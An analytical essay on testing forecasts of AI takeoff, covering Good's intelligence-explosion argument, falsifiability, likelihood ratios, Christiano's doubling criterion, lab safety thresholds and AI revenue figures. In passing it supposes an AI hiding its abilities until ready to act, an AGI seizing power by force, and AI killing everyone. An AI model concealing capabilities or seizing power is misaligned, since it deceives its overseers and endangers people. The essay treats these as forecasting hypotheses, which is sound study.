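# How to test forecasts of AI takeoff and rapid capability growth

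## What takeoff forecasts claim and what counts as a test

Takeoff is AI's transition from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A takeoff forecast predicts how long this transition will take and how much AI will have changed the world before it begins. In a fast takeoff, the transition is short and the world looks fairly ordinary beforehand. In a slow takeoff, AI visibly transforms the economy over years before growth becomes explosive. Some people doubt there will be any explosive change.

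The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog essay on the best-known debate about the subject, a slow takeoff would leave time to test systems somewhat weaker than humans and to bring governments on board. In a fast one, researchers would need to have their safety methods ready in advance, without trial and error. Forecasts of takeoff are also hard to check, because too few predictions have reached their dates to show whose are reliable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. Meanwhile, we can still ask whether a given forecast could turn out wrong, and what evidence would show it.

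### Good's argument and its missing premise

Behind most fast-takeoff forecasts lies the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway rise in AI capability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good sketched it in 1959, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, and gave the standard version in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

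1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

The first three steps leave little room for error. By definition, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task also surpasses them at designing machines. But the ability to build a better machine does not determine how much better it will be, or how much work the next improvement will take. The argument also needs a premise that Good never states, which is that improvements do not get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

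In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers identified the gap and called the assumption that fills it the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in one generation of machines yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on.

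How far capability grows depends heavily on whether the gains from one generation to the next hold steady or shrink. If each generation is 10% more capable than the one that built it, capability grows more than a hundredfold after 49 generations (1.1 to the power 49 is about 107). Chalmers uses a hundredfold increase to illustrate superintelligence. If the gains instead halve each time, the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds 1.22, so capability levels off about a fifth above where it started. In an intermediate case, the gains shrink in proportion to the number of the generation (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%). Capability then has no ceiling, but a hundredfold rise takes more than ten billion billion generations. All three series start with the same 10% step, so an observer who saw one AI system build a slightly better one would learn almost nothing about which series it belonged to. The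 result also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that progress which satisfies the thesis on one measure will fail it on another, such as a logarithmic one.

Economists now treat the premise as something to estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence and reply that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the need for human researchers, computing power or data slows the process. In their rough calibration, the feedback is too weak for progress to keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs, though they think it is strengthening.

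Another limit of Good's argument as a forecast of takeoff is that it starts late. It begins with an ultraintelligent machine, which is already far beyond people, so most of what "takeoff" now covers has happened by then. Good remarks of this earlier period that it is "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. Chalmers argues separately that if people reach human-level AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve, something smarter should follow soon. Machine learning looks extendible, but copying a human brain neuron by neuron may not be, since a more faithful copy is no smarter than the original.

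The other limit is that the argument gives no timescale. Forty-nine generations could take a year or a millennium. To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that machines beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. A related idea, the speed explosion, does give a timescale. If computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers run on the computers, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point. Chalmers notes that this claim is also separate from Good's, because machines could become much faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

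### Arrival, speed and jumps

People arguing about takeoff often conflate three claims: that human-level AI will arrive by some date, that progress after that will be fast, and that there will be a sudden jump.

Arrival dates get the most attention. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. Chalmers records later forecasts, including Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence and Ray Kurzweil's date of 2030 for human-level AI. He also records Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later withdrew. Definitions alone can move such dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

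These arrival dates don't imply anything about the speed of takeoff. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would be a surprise, yet he thought it reasonable to expect the steps beyond human level to take only years. Someone else could consistently expect human-level AI next year and expect those further steps to take thirty years. Sarma and colleagues find that arrival forecasts have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, but that shift alone isn't evidence for a fast takeoff.

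A jump, by contrast, is a break in the curve, where a capability appears without a slightly worse version the year before. Yudkowsky compares it to the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or lacks. He also cites the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a roughly fourfold increase in neurons brought language, mathematics and spaceships, though similar earlier increases had changed little. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains were available that it had not taken, whereas AI companies constantly look for usefulness and will take such gains as they appear. Progress can also be fast without a jump. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, which is a perfectly smooth curve. Hardly anyone notices the year it goes from 5 to 15, but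 the later year in which it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. A smooth record of past progress is therefore evidence against a jump, but it doesn't settle how fast future progress will be.

Three broad positions have formed around these claims. The gradualists include the economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky in 2008 that AI would change the world as farming and industry had, through many inventions over decades or longer. Christiano argued in 2018 that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. He is a gradualist only by comparison, and gives fast takeoff a chance of about one in three. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of fast takeoff and expects it to last between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. The sceptics doubt that there will be an explosion at all. The philosopher David Thorstad argues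 in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea rests on scientifically implausible growth assumptions, which amounts to rejecting the premise missing from Good's argument. Thorstad names Good, Chalmers, Ray Solomonoff, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell as defenders of the idea. They need not share Yudkowsky's timetable. Chalmers's official version, for example, allows decades for each step.

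### Falsifiability and auxiliary assumptions

The usual standard for a testable claim comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he compares laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, so a single working one would refute it. A claim is falsifiable when it rules out some possible observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Einstein's theory impressed Popper because it made a risky prediction. It implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which seemed highly improbable under the physics of the day, and Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper thought psychoanalysis took no such risk, since its followers could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dives in to save one equally well. He wanted investigators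 to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory.

An untestable claim can still have value. Popper's example is Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, which at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it. Astronomers later worked out how to test it. Takeoff forecasts may well become testable in the same way, as researchers find measurements for which the forecasts predict different results.

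A theory seldom yields a prediction without auxiliary assumptions about instruments, background conditions and much else, so when the prediction fails, a defender can always blame one of those assumptions. This is known as the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Popper accepted it, but asked whether the defender's response exposes the theory to a new test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives two of his examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that there was an unseen planet. They tested this by calculating where the planet should be, and observers found Neptune in 1846. When capitalism failed to collapse as Marxists had predicted, they blamed counter-revolutionaries. They didn't say which actions were responsible or what to expect instead, so this defence, which Popper called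 ad hoc, gave no new way to test Marxism.

The takeoff debate has rescues of both kinds. Christiano expects AI to speed up economic growth well before it becomes overwhelming. Yudkowsky answers that growth figures may not show this, because regulators may keep capable systems off the market, as they could with self-driving cars, and because an AI with plans of its own may hide its abilities until it is ready to act. The point about regulation resembles the unseen planet because anyone can check it by looking for systems that perform well in trials but lack permission to operate. The point about hidden abilities is much weaker as it stands, because it makes the years before a fast takeoff look the same as the years before no takeoff at all. To rescue the forecast properly, its defenders would have to name some trace that concealment should leave, such as a gap between a model's scores in ordinary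 tests and its performance when investigators work to draw out its full ability.

Sceptics and gradualists can also explain away evidence against their views. A sceptic can dismiss any rise in test scores as narrow skill, and a gradualist can blame slow adoption or poor statistics when the expected growth doesn't appear. Cunningham and colleagues make the sceptic's reply testable by separating narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from broad ones of wider economic value. Researchers can then measure whether the narrow capabilities are improving faster than the broad ones.

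Chalmers qualifies each premise of his argument for a singularity with "absent defeaters". A defeater is a disaster, a lack of inclination, or active prevention that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. Diminishing returns, for example, are not a defeater, so if they prevented the explosion, his argument would be wrong.

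### How the form of a forecast decides whether it can fail

The claim that an intelligence explosion will happen some day, with no date given, is what Popper calls a strictly existential statement. "There are white ravens" is another. One white raven would prove it, but no number of black ones could disprove it, because nobody can search all of space and time. Likewise, an explosion would confirm the forecast, but no number of years without one could refute it. The sceptic's claim that an explosion will never happen is a prohibition, which one explosion would refute but no amount of waiting could prove.

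A deadline makes a forecast refutable because it limits the search for the predicted event to a finite period. "There will be an intelligence explosion by the end of 2030" can be judged true or false on 1 January 2031, provided its author has said what would count as an explosion. If none has happened by then, the forecast is refuted, and moving the date only creates a new forecast.

Most claims about takeoff speed have a third, conditional form, such as "if AI reaches level A, it will reach level B within a year." Chalmers's second and third premises have this form, with "soon after" instead of "within a year." Such a claim can be refuted only if AI reaches A and then doesn't reach B within a year. Until AI reaches A, the claim is untested, so a forecaster who makes only this claim can go decades without any risk of being proved wrong. This isn't a flaw in the claim, but the forecaster deserves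 no credit for it while it is untested. Once AI does reach A, people may be tempted to decide that it wasn't really A, so A has to be defined beforehand.

People often assert a date and a conditional together, so when the forecast fails, we have to work out which part was wrong. Suppose someone predicts A by 2030 and B within a year of A. If 2030 passes without A, the combined forecast is false, but the claim about speed is still untested. Similarly, the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, which is evidence against Good's timing but hardly any evidence against his view of what such a machine would do. To test a conditional before its condition comes true, we have to work out what the mechanism behind it implies about earlier years.

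### Weighing a forecast that gives a probability

Good also gave his date only as "more probable than not". An event with a probability of 51% fails to happen 49% of the time, so the passing of the year 2000 did not strictly refute him. Popper recognized this general problem with probabilistic claims. After a long run of heads, people rightly give up the idea that a coin is fair, but no finite run contradicts that idea, because a fair coin can produce any run. Popper proposed a methodological rule that investigators treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. The rule works for coins, which one can toss a thousand times. It is harder to apply to a takeoff, because a takeoff happens at most once and few forecasters give any single observation a probability close to zero beforehand.

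We can compare forecasts using the likelihood ratio, which is the number of times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying the odds we gave the hypotheses beforehand by this ratio gives the odds we should hold afterwards. Good was an early champion of this approach. He held that a rational person should take both prior probabilities and likelihoods into account in every practical inference, and he called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence".

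To illustrate with invented likelihoods, suppose AI reaches level B within a year of reaching level A. The fast-takeoff forecaster gave this a probability of 60%, and the gradualist gave it 15%. An onlooker considers only these two hypotheses and starts with Christiano's one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, which is odds of 1 to 2.

- If B arrives within the year, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.15 = 4. The odds become 4 to 2, and the probability of the fast-takeoff view rises from 33% to 67%.
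- If it does not, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47. The odds become 0.47 to 2, and the probability falls to 19%.

Neither result refutes either forecaster, but both should shift the onlooker's probabilities. Three misses on independent questions with the same numbers would lower the onlooker's probability for the fast-takeoff view to about 5%. Independence is a demanding condition, because three readings of the same trend in successive months are close to one observation. If both forecasters had said 60%, the ratio would have been 1 and the result would not have helped the onlooker choose between them, however striking it was.

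The same arithmetic shows how auxiliary assumptions affect a test. Suppose the fast-takeoff forecaster says in advance that, even if the theory is right, there is a 50% chance that regulation or concealment will keep B out of sight for the year. The probability of seeing B under that view drops from 60% to 30%, and the probability of not seeing it rises from 40% to 70%. A miss is now weaker evidence against the view, because the ratio is 0.70 / 0.85, about 0.82, and the onlooker ends at 29% instead of 19%. A hit is also weaker evidence for it, since the ratio falls from 4 to 2 and the onlooker only gets to 50%. A forecaster who first brings up regulation after a miss is asking for the smaller penalty, even though a hit would have counted fully in the theory's favor.

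## How to state a takeoff forecast so that it can fail

Forecasters can avoid most arguments about excuses by writing down exactly what they expect before anyone knows the result. A complete takeoff forecast has eight parts: an event that starts the clock, an event that stops it, the longest time allowed between them, a measure, a source for the data, a deadline, a list of exemptions and a probability. "Progress will be explosive after AGI" has at most one of these, the event that starts the clock. Even that is unclear, because AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, and people disagree about whether it already exists.

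### Turning a vague sentence into a forecast

When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, president Greg Brockman said that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. Only days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". A forecast of explosive progress within a year of AGI falls due in September 2027 if Brockman is right, but the year has not begun if he is wrong. OpenAI's charter defines AGI more specifically, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is a better start event, but somebody still has to list the work and decide how much of it counts as "most".

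Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which models how AI might speed up its own development, defines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson weights each task by the pay people earned for doing it in 2020, so a task that accounted for 2% of the pay counts as 2% of all cognitive tasks. He counts AI as able to perform a task only if organisations could profitably hand the task to AI within a year of making that a priority. The forecast can then start the clock when AI is able to perform 90% of cognitive tasks. Davidson admits that nobody can yet measure such percentages directly, so the forecast also has to name a panel that will test AI on a sample of the tasks.

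"Explosive progress" is just as unclear, because it could refer to AI's abilities or to its effects on the world. Davidson calls these capability takeoff and impact takeoff. Capability takeoff concerns how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence. Impact takeoff concerns how long AI takes to go from having a significant effect on the world, such as adding $5 trillion a year to world output, to having a transformative one, such as raising the rate of economic growth tenfold.

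Capability and impact can take off at different speeds. If regulation and safety concerns keep very capable AI out of most of the economy for decades, a fast capability takeoff leads to a slow impact takeoff. Alternatively, AI might improve gradually while regulation limits its economic effects, until an AGI with its own goals seizes power by force. The impact would then be far more sudden than the improvement. A forecaster who doesn't specify which kind of takeoff they mean can claim success if either happens. The example here is about capability.

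A takeoff forecast needs a measure of capability, and the forecaster has to fix the test conditions as well as the test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which requires an AI to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 99.9% with a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% on the standard set-up, which does not. Anyone who compared an older model's standard score with Astra's higher one would mistake up to 37 points from the change of set-up for progress. A test like this also has a ceiling, so after a score of 99.9% no later model can show explosive progress on it. The forecast needs an open-ended scale and a baseline, such as the gain over the two years before the start event.

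The forecast also needs an interval, here two years from the start event, and a deadline by which that event has to happen.

Exemptions need the most care because forecasters usually find their excuses there. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused some training and held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Suppose a forecaster had predicted a sharp rise in the scores of released models and it didn't appear. The forecaster could blame the pause, and might be right, but nobody could tell how much of the shortfall it explained. It is better to state beforehand that a pause extends the forecast's deadline only by the length of the pause. A two-week pause then couldn't excuse a forecast that was off by two years.

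With a probability for each step, the finished forecast might read:

> By 31 December 2030, the panel will announce that AI can perform at least 90% of the listed tasks, weighted by 2020 pay (probability 40%). If it does, the best score on the named index will rise at least ten times as much in the two years after the announcement as in the two years before it (probability 60%). The index's publisher will supply the scores, using today's version and test set-up. Time during a government ban on training the most advanced models does not count.

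This forecaster gives a 24% probability that the start event and the tenfold rise both happen (0.4 × 0.6), 16% that the start event happens without the tenfold rise, and 60% that the start event does not happen by the deadline. The claim about speed can fail only in the 16% case. Readers may prefer a different index or a shorter interval, but they can see what the forecaster is claiming and, barring bans, will know by the end of 2032 whether it came true.

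### What the main definitions rule out

The definitions people use leave out several of these parts. They also differ in what would refute them and in how long it would take to find out.

| Forecast | What would refute it | When the verdict arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's fast takeoff: superintelligence follows human-level AI within days | Human-level AI exists for months without superintelligence | Weeks after human-level AI, if people agree on when that was |
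| Christiano's slow takeoff: a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it | After the one-year doubling |
| A jump: one new system brings ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate | AI passes a named level in smaller steps | The day a system passes that level |
| Tenfold acceleration: technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years | Five years pass without it | Up to five years after AI takes over research |

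Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a takeoff as fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These intervals differ widely, but it is hard to know when to start counting. AI may surpass people at one kind of work years before it matches them at another, so two observers could easily disagree by three years about when it reached "human level". With that much uncertainty about the start, they couldn't tell a takeoff of three days from one of three years.

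Davidson starts counting earlier. His main measure is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His central estimate was about three years, with another one to twelve months to reach superintelligence. The same forecast therefore describes a takeoff of up to a year if counted from full automation, or about four years if counted from 20%, so gradualists and believers in fast takeoff could both cite it in support.

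A forecast of a jump has a clearer start, because it concerns a single new system. The size of the jump, in years, is the unexpected part of the gain divided by the earlier yearly rate. Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new system appears six months after the last one with a score 105 points higher. The trend accounts for 5 points, and the other 100 equal ten years of progress. The result depends heavily on the shape of the trend. If a quantity has been doubling every year, a thousandfold jump equals ten years of progress, but measured against a straight line through the last year's gain, it equals about two thousand.

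A forecaster who predicts a jump also has to name the measure and the level at which it will occur. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, broke the trend in Go performance with very little innovation over earlier AI. Whether it counts as a jump therefore depends on whether one measures playing strength or technique. Yudkowsky also predicted that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that seemed to lead up to it. I take this to mean that anyone who picks the measure afterwards can almost always find either a smooth lead-up or a jump.

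The tenfold acceleration comes from a survey question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Researchers were asked how likely it was that the following argument was broadly correct: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance" (41–60%) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. These answers are hard to score as forecasts because the argument is only that the acceleration "could" happen, which may be true even if it never does. The question also doesn't specify a measure of technological progress.

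It is also unclear which event starts the five years. In the question, they begin when AI does nearly all research, but Grace and colleagues report the answers as if they began when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone uses them that way. If such machines arrive in 2047, the survey's median date, we would know in 2052 whether a five-year forecast was right. Other questions in the survey gave explicit intervals, and the answers varied greatly with the interval. The median researcher put the chance of explosive progress at 20% within two years of such machines and 80% within thirty.

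### Christiano's doubling criterion

Christiano's 2018 criterion is the most precise of these definitions. He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, since (1 + *g*)⁴ = 2 gives *g* = 2^(1/4) − 1. Doubling in one year takes growth of 100%. At the recent rate of about 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) before a two-year one (about 41% a year).

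The criterion works only if "before" means that the four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling begins. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth. Almost seven weeks before that fourth year ends, output is already twice what it was four years earlier. If the four-year doubling only had to finish first, nearly every explosion would count as slow.

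Even on this reading, a slow takeoff can be quick. Suppose the annual growth rate roughly doubles each year, from a normal 3% to 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100%. Over the four years before the last one, output grows by a factor of 1.06 × 1.12 × 1.25 × 1.50, or about 2.2, so this counts as a slow takeoff even though growth rises from 3% to 100% in five years.

Another example shows why nobody can settle the question early. Suppose growth is 3% in 2028 and 2029, then 19% in 2030 and 2031. At the end of 2031, both verdicts are still possible:

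- If output doubles in 2032, the takeoff is fast, because output grew by only about 50% over the previous four years.
- If growth stays at 19% through 2033, a four-year doubling is complete. This refutes anyone who said there wouldn't be one, but it becomes a slow takeoff only if a one-year doubling follows. If growth then falls back to 3%, there has been no takeoff in Christiano's sense.

In either case, nobody can fully judge the forecast until world output has doubled within a year and statisticians have published the figures. The criterion is useful for scoring forecasters afterwards, but not for warning people that a fast takeoff is coming.

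In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He was happy to bet against a four-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days would count as the first one-year doubling. Nobody would survive to confirm his forecast, but a completed four-year doubling before then would refute it.

Davidson suggests two variations. The first is the ratio between successive doubling times. He calls a takeoff fast if the ratio is 4 or more and slow if it is 2 or less. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. The ratio of 4 is fast by Davidson's standard, yet the path meets Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff. Davidson's second variation is the time it takes for growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. This can be measured earlier, because growth only has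 to reach 20%, not stay there for four years.

All of these measure impact takeoff, which may lag far behind capability. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and physical capital stay the same. AI could therefore become far more capable than people some time before it showed up in the growth figures.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

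AI companies need earlier signals, because their safety rules are supposed to apply before anything goes wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research agent or a measured acceleration. For the acceleration to count, a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, must take a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace must last for several months. OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks, which implies twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

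Anthropic and Google have used smaller multiples. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set a threshold at two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also gave a doubling as its example of substantial acceleration, measured against 2020 to 2024. It had a separate threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI.

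An online essay, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, calls OpenAI's Critical threshold "hardly falsifiable". OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one pair of releases with another, or say how many months "several" means. The essay also objects that the threshold comes too late. If "several" means six, AI will have made as much progress as it would in two and a half years at the 2024 pace before the acceleration counts as Critical.

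A lower multiple would give an earlier warning but be harder to verify. The essay cites Epoch AI's estimate of the pace at which training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The slowest pace in that range is about a third of the fastest, so a twofold acceleration could easily go undetected because of this uncertainty, while a fivefold one would be easier to detect.

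The essay instead proposes a rule to halt when AI reaches a time horizon of two months, meaning that it has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person two months of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, would measure the time horizon, and an independent body would decide whether to halt. The essay calls two months somewhat arbitrary, but outsiders could at least check whether AI had reached it. OpenAI has since proposed its own shared thresholds. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI would measure them partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

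A forecaster who relies on a company's threshold should also specify which version. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework. If the company changes the threshold, the forecast should keep the old wording.

### Which thresholds AI has crossed

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached the company's High threshold. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at that level to be available outside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz lists the tests behind the rating in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, the model had to work out from code and logs why research experiments had failed. In another, it had to reduce the time needed to train a small language model.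 The threshold is defined by how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers, but these tests measure only skills that a research assistant needs. Mowshowitz considers the tests good enough when combined with experience of using the model inside the company.

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for governments to revise plans based on a long wait for AGI: AI that can autonomously complete software engineering projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They don't present these triggers as tests of takeoff speed.

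Whether AI has crossed the software trigger depends on what "autonomously" means. If an engineer may check on the work and give occasional directions, AI has very probably crossed it. If AI has to work without any help and succeed on most projects it attempts, that is less clear. Sarma and colleagues don't give a success rate, or say whether the weeks are the AI's running time or the time people would need.

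Whether AI has met the research trigger also depends on how one counts research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company's research organisation records 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. By that count, agents supply about three quarters of the workdays (3.1 out of 4.1), and AI has met the trigger at OpenAI. But an agent's workday may achieve less than a person's, and agents still did little high-level planning. If a part of research counts as automated only when people no longer need to direct it, the automated share could be well under half.

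Crossing any of these thresholds would be weak evidence about whether takeoff will be fast. Gradualists expect AI to become a good research assistant before it can replace researchers, and believers in fast takeoff can agree. Steady progress would also be enough to meet the software trigger. Sarma and colleagues note that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that AI would be able to complete week-long projects by the late 2020s if that pace simply continued. Reaching that point sooner would be evidence that the trend had become steeper, but not that it would keep getting steeper.

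The 50% trigger could also be met when research speeds up only modestly. If AI does half of the research work instantly and people do the other half at their usual speed, research goes only twice as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do 80% of the work to make research five times as fast.

The time between two thresholds would be a better test. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating gives a start date of 17 November 2026, and the end event would be an OpenAI model reaching the Critical threshold in the April 2025 framework. Forecasters would first have to agree on a measure of generational improvement and read the threshold's "several months" as six. Each could then state the probability that an OpenAI model will reach Critical by 17 November 2027. The measured acceleration would have to begin by mid-May 2027 to last six months by that date.

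## What fast takeoff predicts before it begins

Nobody can measure the speed of a takeoff before it starts, but the fast-takeoff view also predicts that AI will change the world relatively little in the years beforehand. If AI generates enormous revenue and no fast takeoff follows, the view should lose some support. How much depends on what its defenders expected these years to look like, which few of them have said.

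In 2023, Paul Christiano tried to fill this gap in an online exchange with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks a fast takeoff is probable. Christiano wrote down a prediction on behalf of the fast-takeoff view and calculated how inaccurate it had been so far. Byrnes replied that the view implied no such prediction.

### Christiano's range

Christiano's measure is the yearly economic impact of general AI systems just before growth becomes explosive. If takeoff is slow, these systems will already be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year, and the automation of the whole economy will look like the continuation of a trend. If takeoff is fast, they will be earning less, though Christiano doesn't know how much less. He suggests a range from $10 million, which ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion.

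He then spreads the fast view's probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, so that every tenfold increase gets the same share. The range from $10 million to $10 trillion contains six tenfold increases. Under the fast view, there is therefore a one-in-six chance that takeoff begins while AI earns between $10 million and $100 million a year, the same chance for $100 million to $1 billion, and so on.

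Whenever revenue passes a level without a takeoff, the fast view loses the probability it had placed below that level. The slow view loses nothing, because it expected revenue to pass all of these levels. The likelihood ratio in favour of slow takeoff is therefore 1 divided by the share of the range that still lies ahead:

- At $1 billion a year, four of the six steps remain, and the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5.
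- At $100 billion, two steps remain, and the ratio is 6/2 = 3.
- At $1 trillion, one step remains, and the ratio is 6.

An onlooker who initially gave fast takeoff a one-in-three chance would lower that estimate to 25% when revenue reached $1 billion, 14% at $100 billion and 8% at $1 trillion. Christiano guessed that revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, so he thought people should already have made the first update. He complained that believers in fast takeoff, particularly Yudkowsky, were not acknowledging it.

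### AI revenue in late 2026

Christiano was counting revenue from general-purpose systems built on very large neural networks. A count for late 2026 can start with Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies best known for selling little else. Anthropic's run rate, which scales up a recent period's sales to a full year, was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Their combined run rate of about $131 billion is past about 69% of Christiano's range, so the ratio is 1/0.31, or about 3.2, and the onlooker's probability is just under 14%.

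This total leaves out Google, Meta and all Chinese developers, and the figures in it are uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in September, while NDTV Profit gives roughly $50 billion for the same month, presumably because the two figures count different things. Anthropic's run rate partly reflects a one-month surge that Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calls startling. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) puts the company's revenue for April to June at $11.6 billion, which comes to only $46 billion a year.

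Errors of this size hardly matter on a logarithmic scale. If we use Anthropic's April-to-June revenue instead of its run rate, the total is $96 billion and the ratio is 3.0. If we use the higher figure for OpenAI, the total is $151 billion and the ratio is 3.3. Adding all cloud computing revenue from Microsoft's Azure and Google would bring the total to $387 billion a year, but raise the ratio to only 4.2. That revenue was $33.2 billion for Azure and $30.7 billion for Google in the September quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

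The cloud total is certainly too high. Many cloud customers don't use AI, and some of the money is counted twice because OpenAI and Anthropic spend much of their revenue on cloud computing. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI that quarter. It attributes all of this to Microsoft's 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, but 20% of $50 billion a year is only $2.5 billion a quarter, so most of the $10 billion probably came from something else, such as payments for computing.

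Christiano thought cost might be a better measure than revenue, since revenue depends on whether a transaction happens within one company or between two. Microsoft expects to spend $170 billion on capital investments in 2026, largely because of AI. That figure alone would give a ratio of 3.4.

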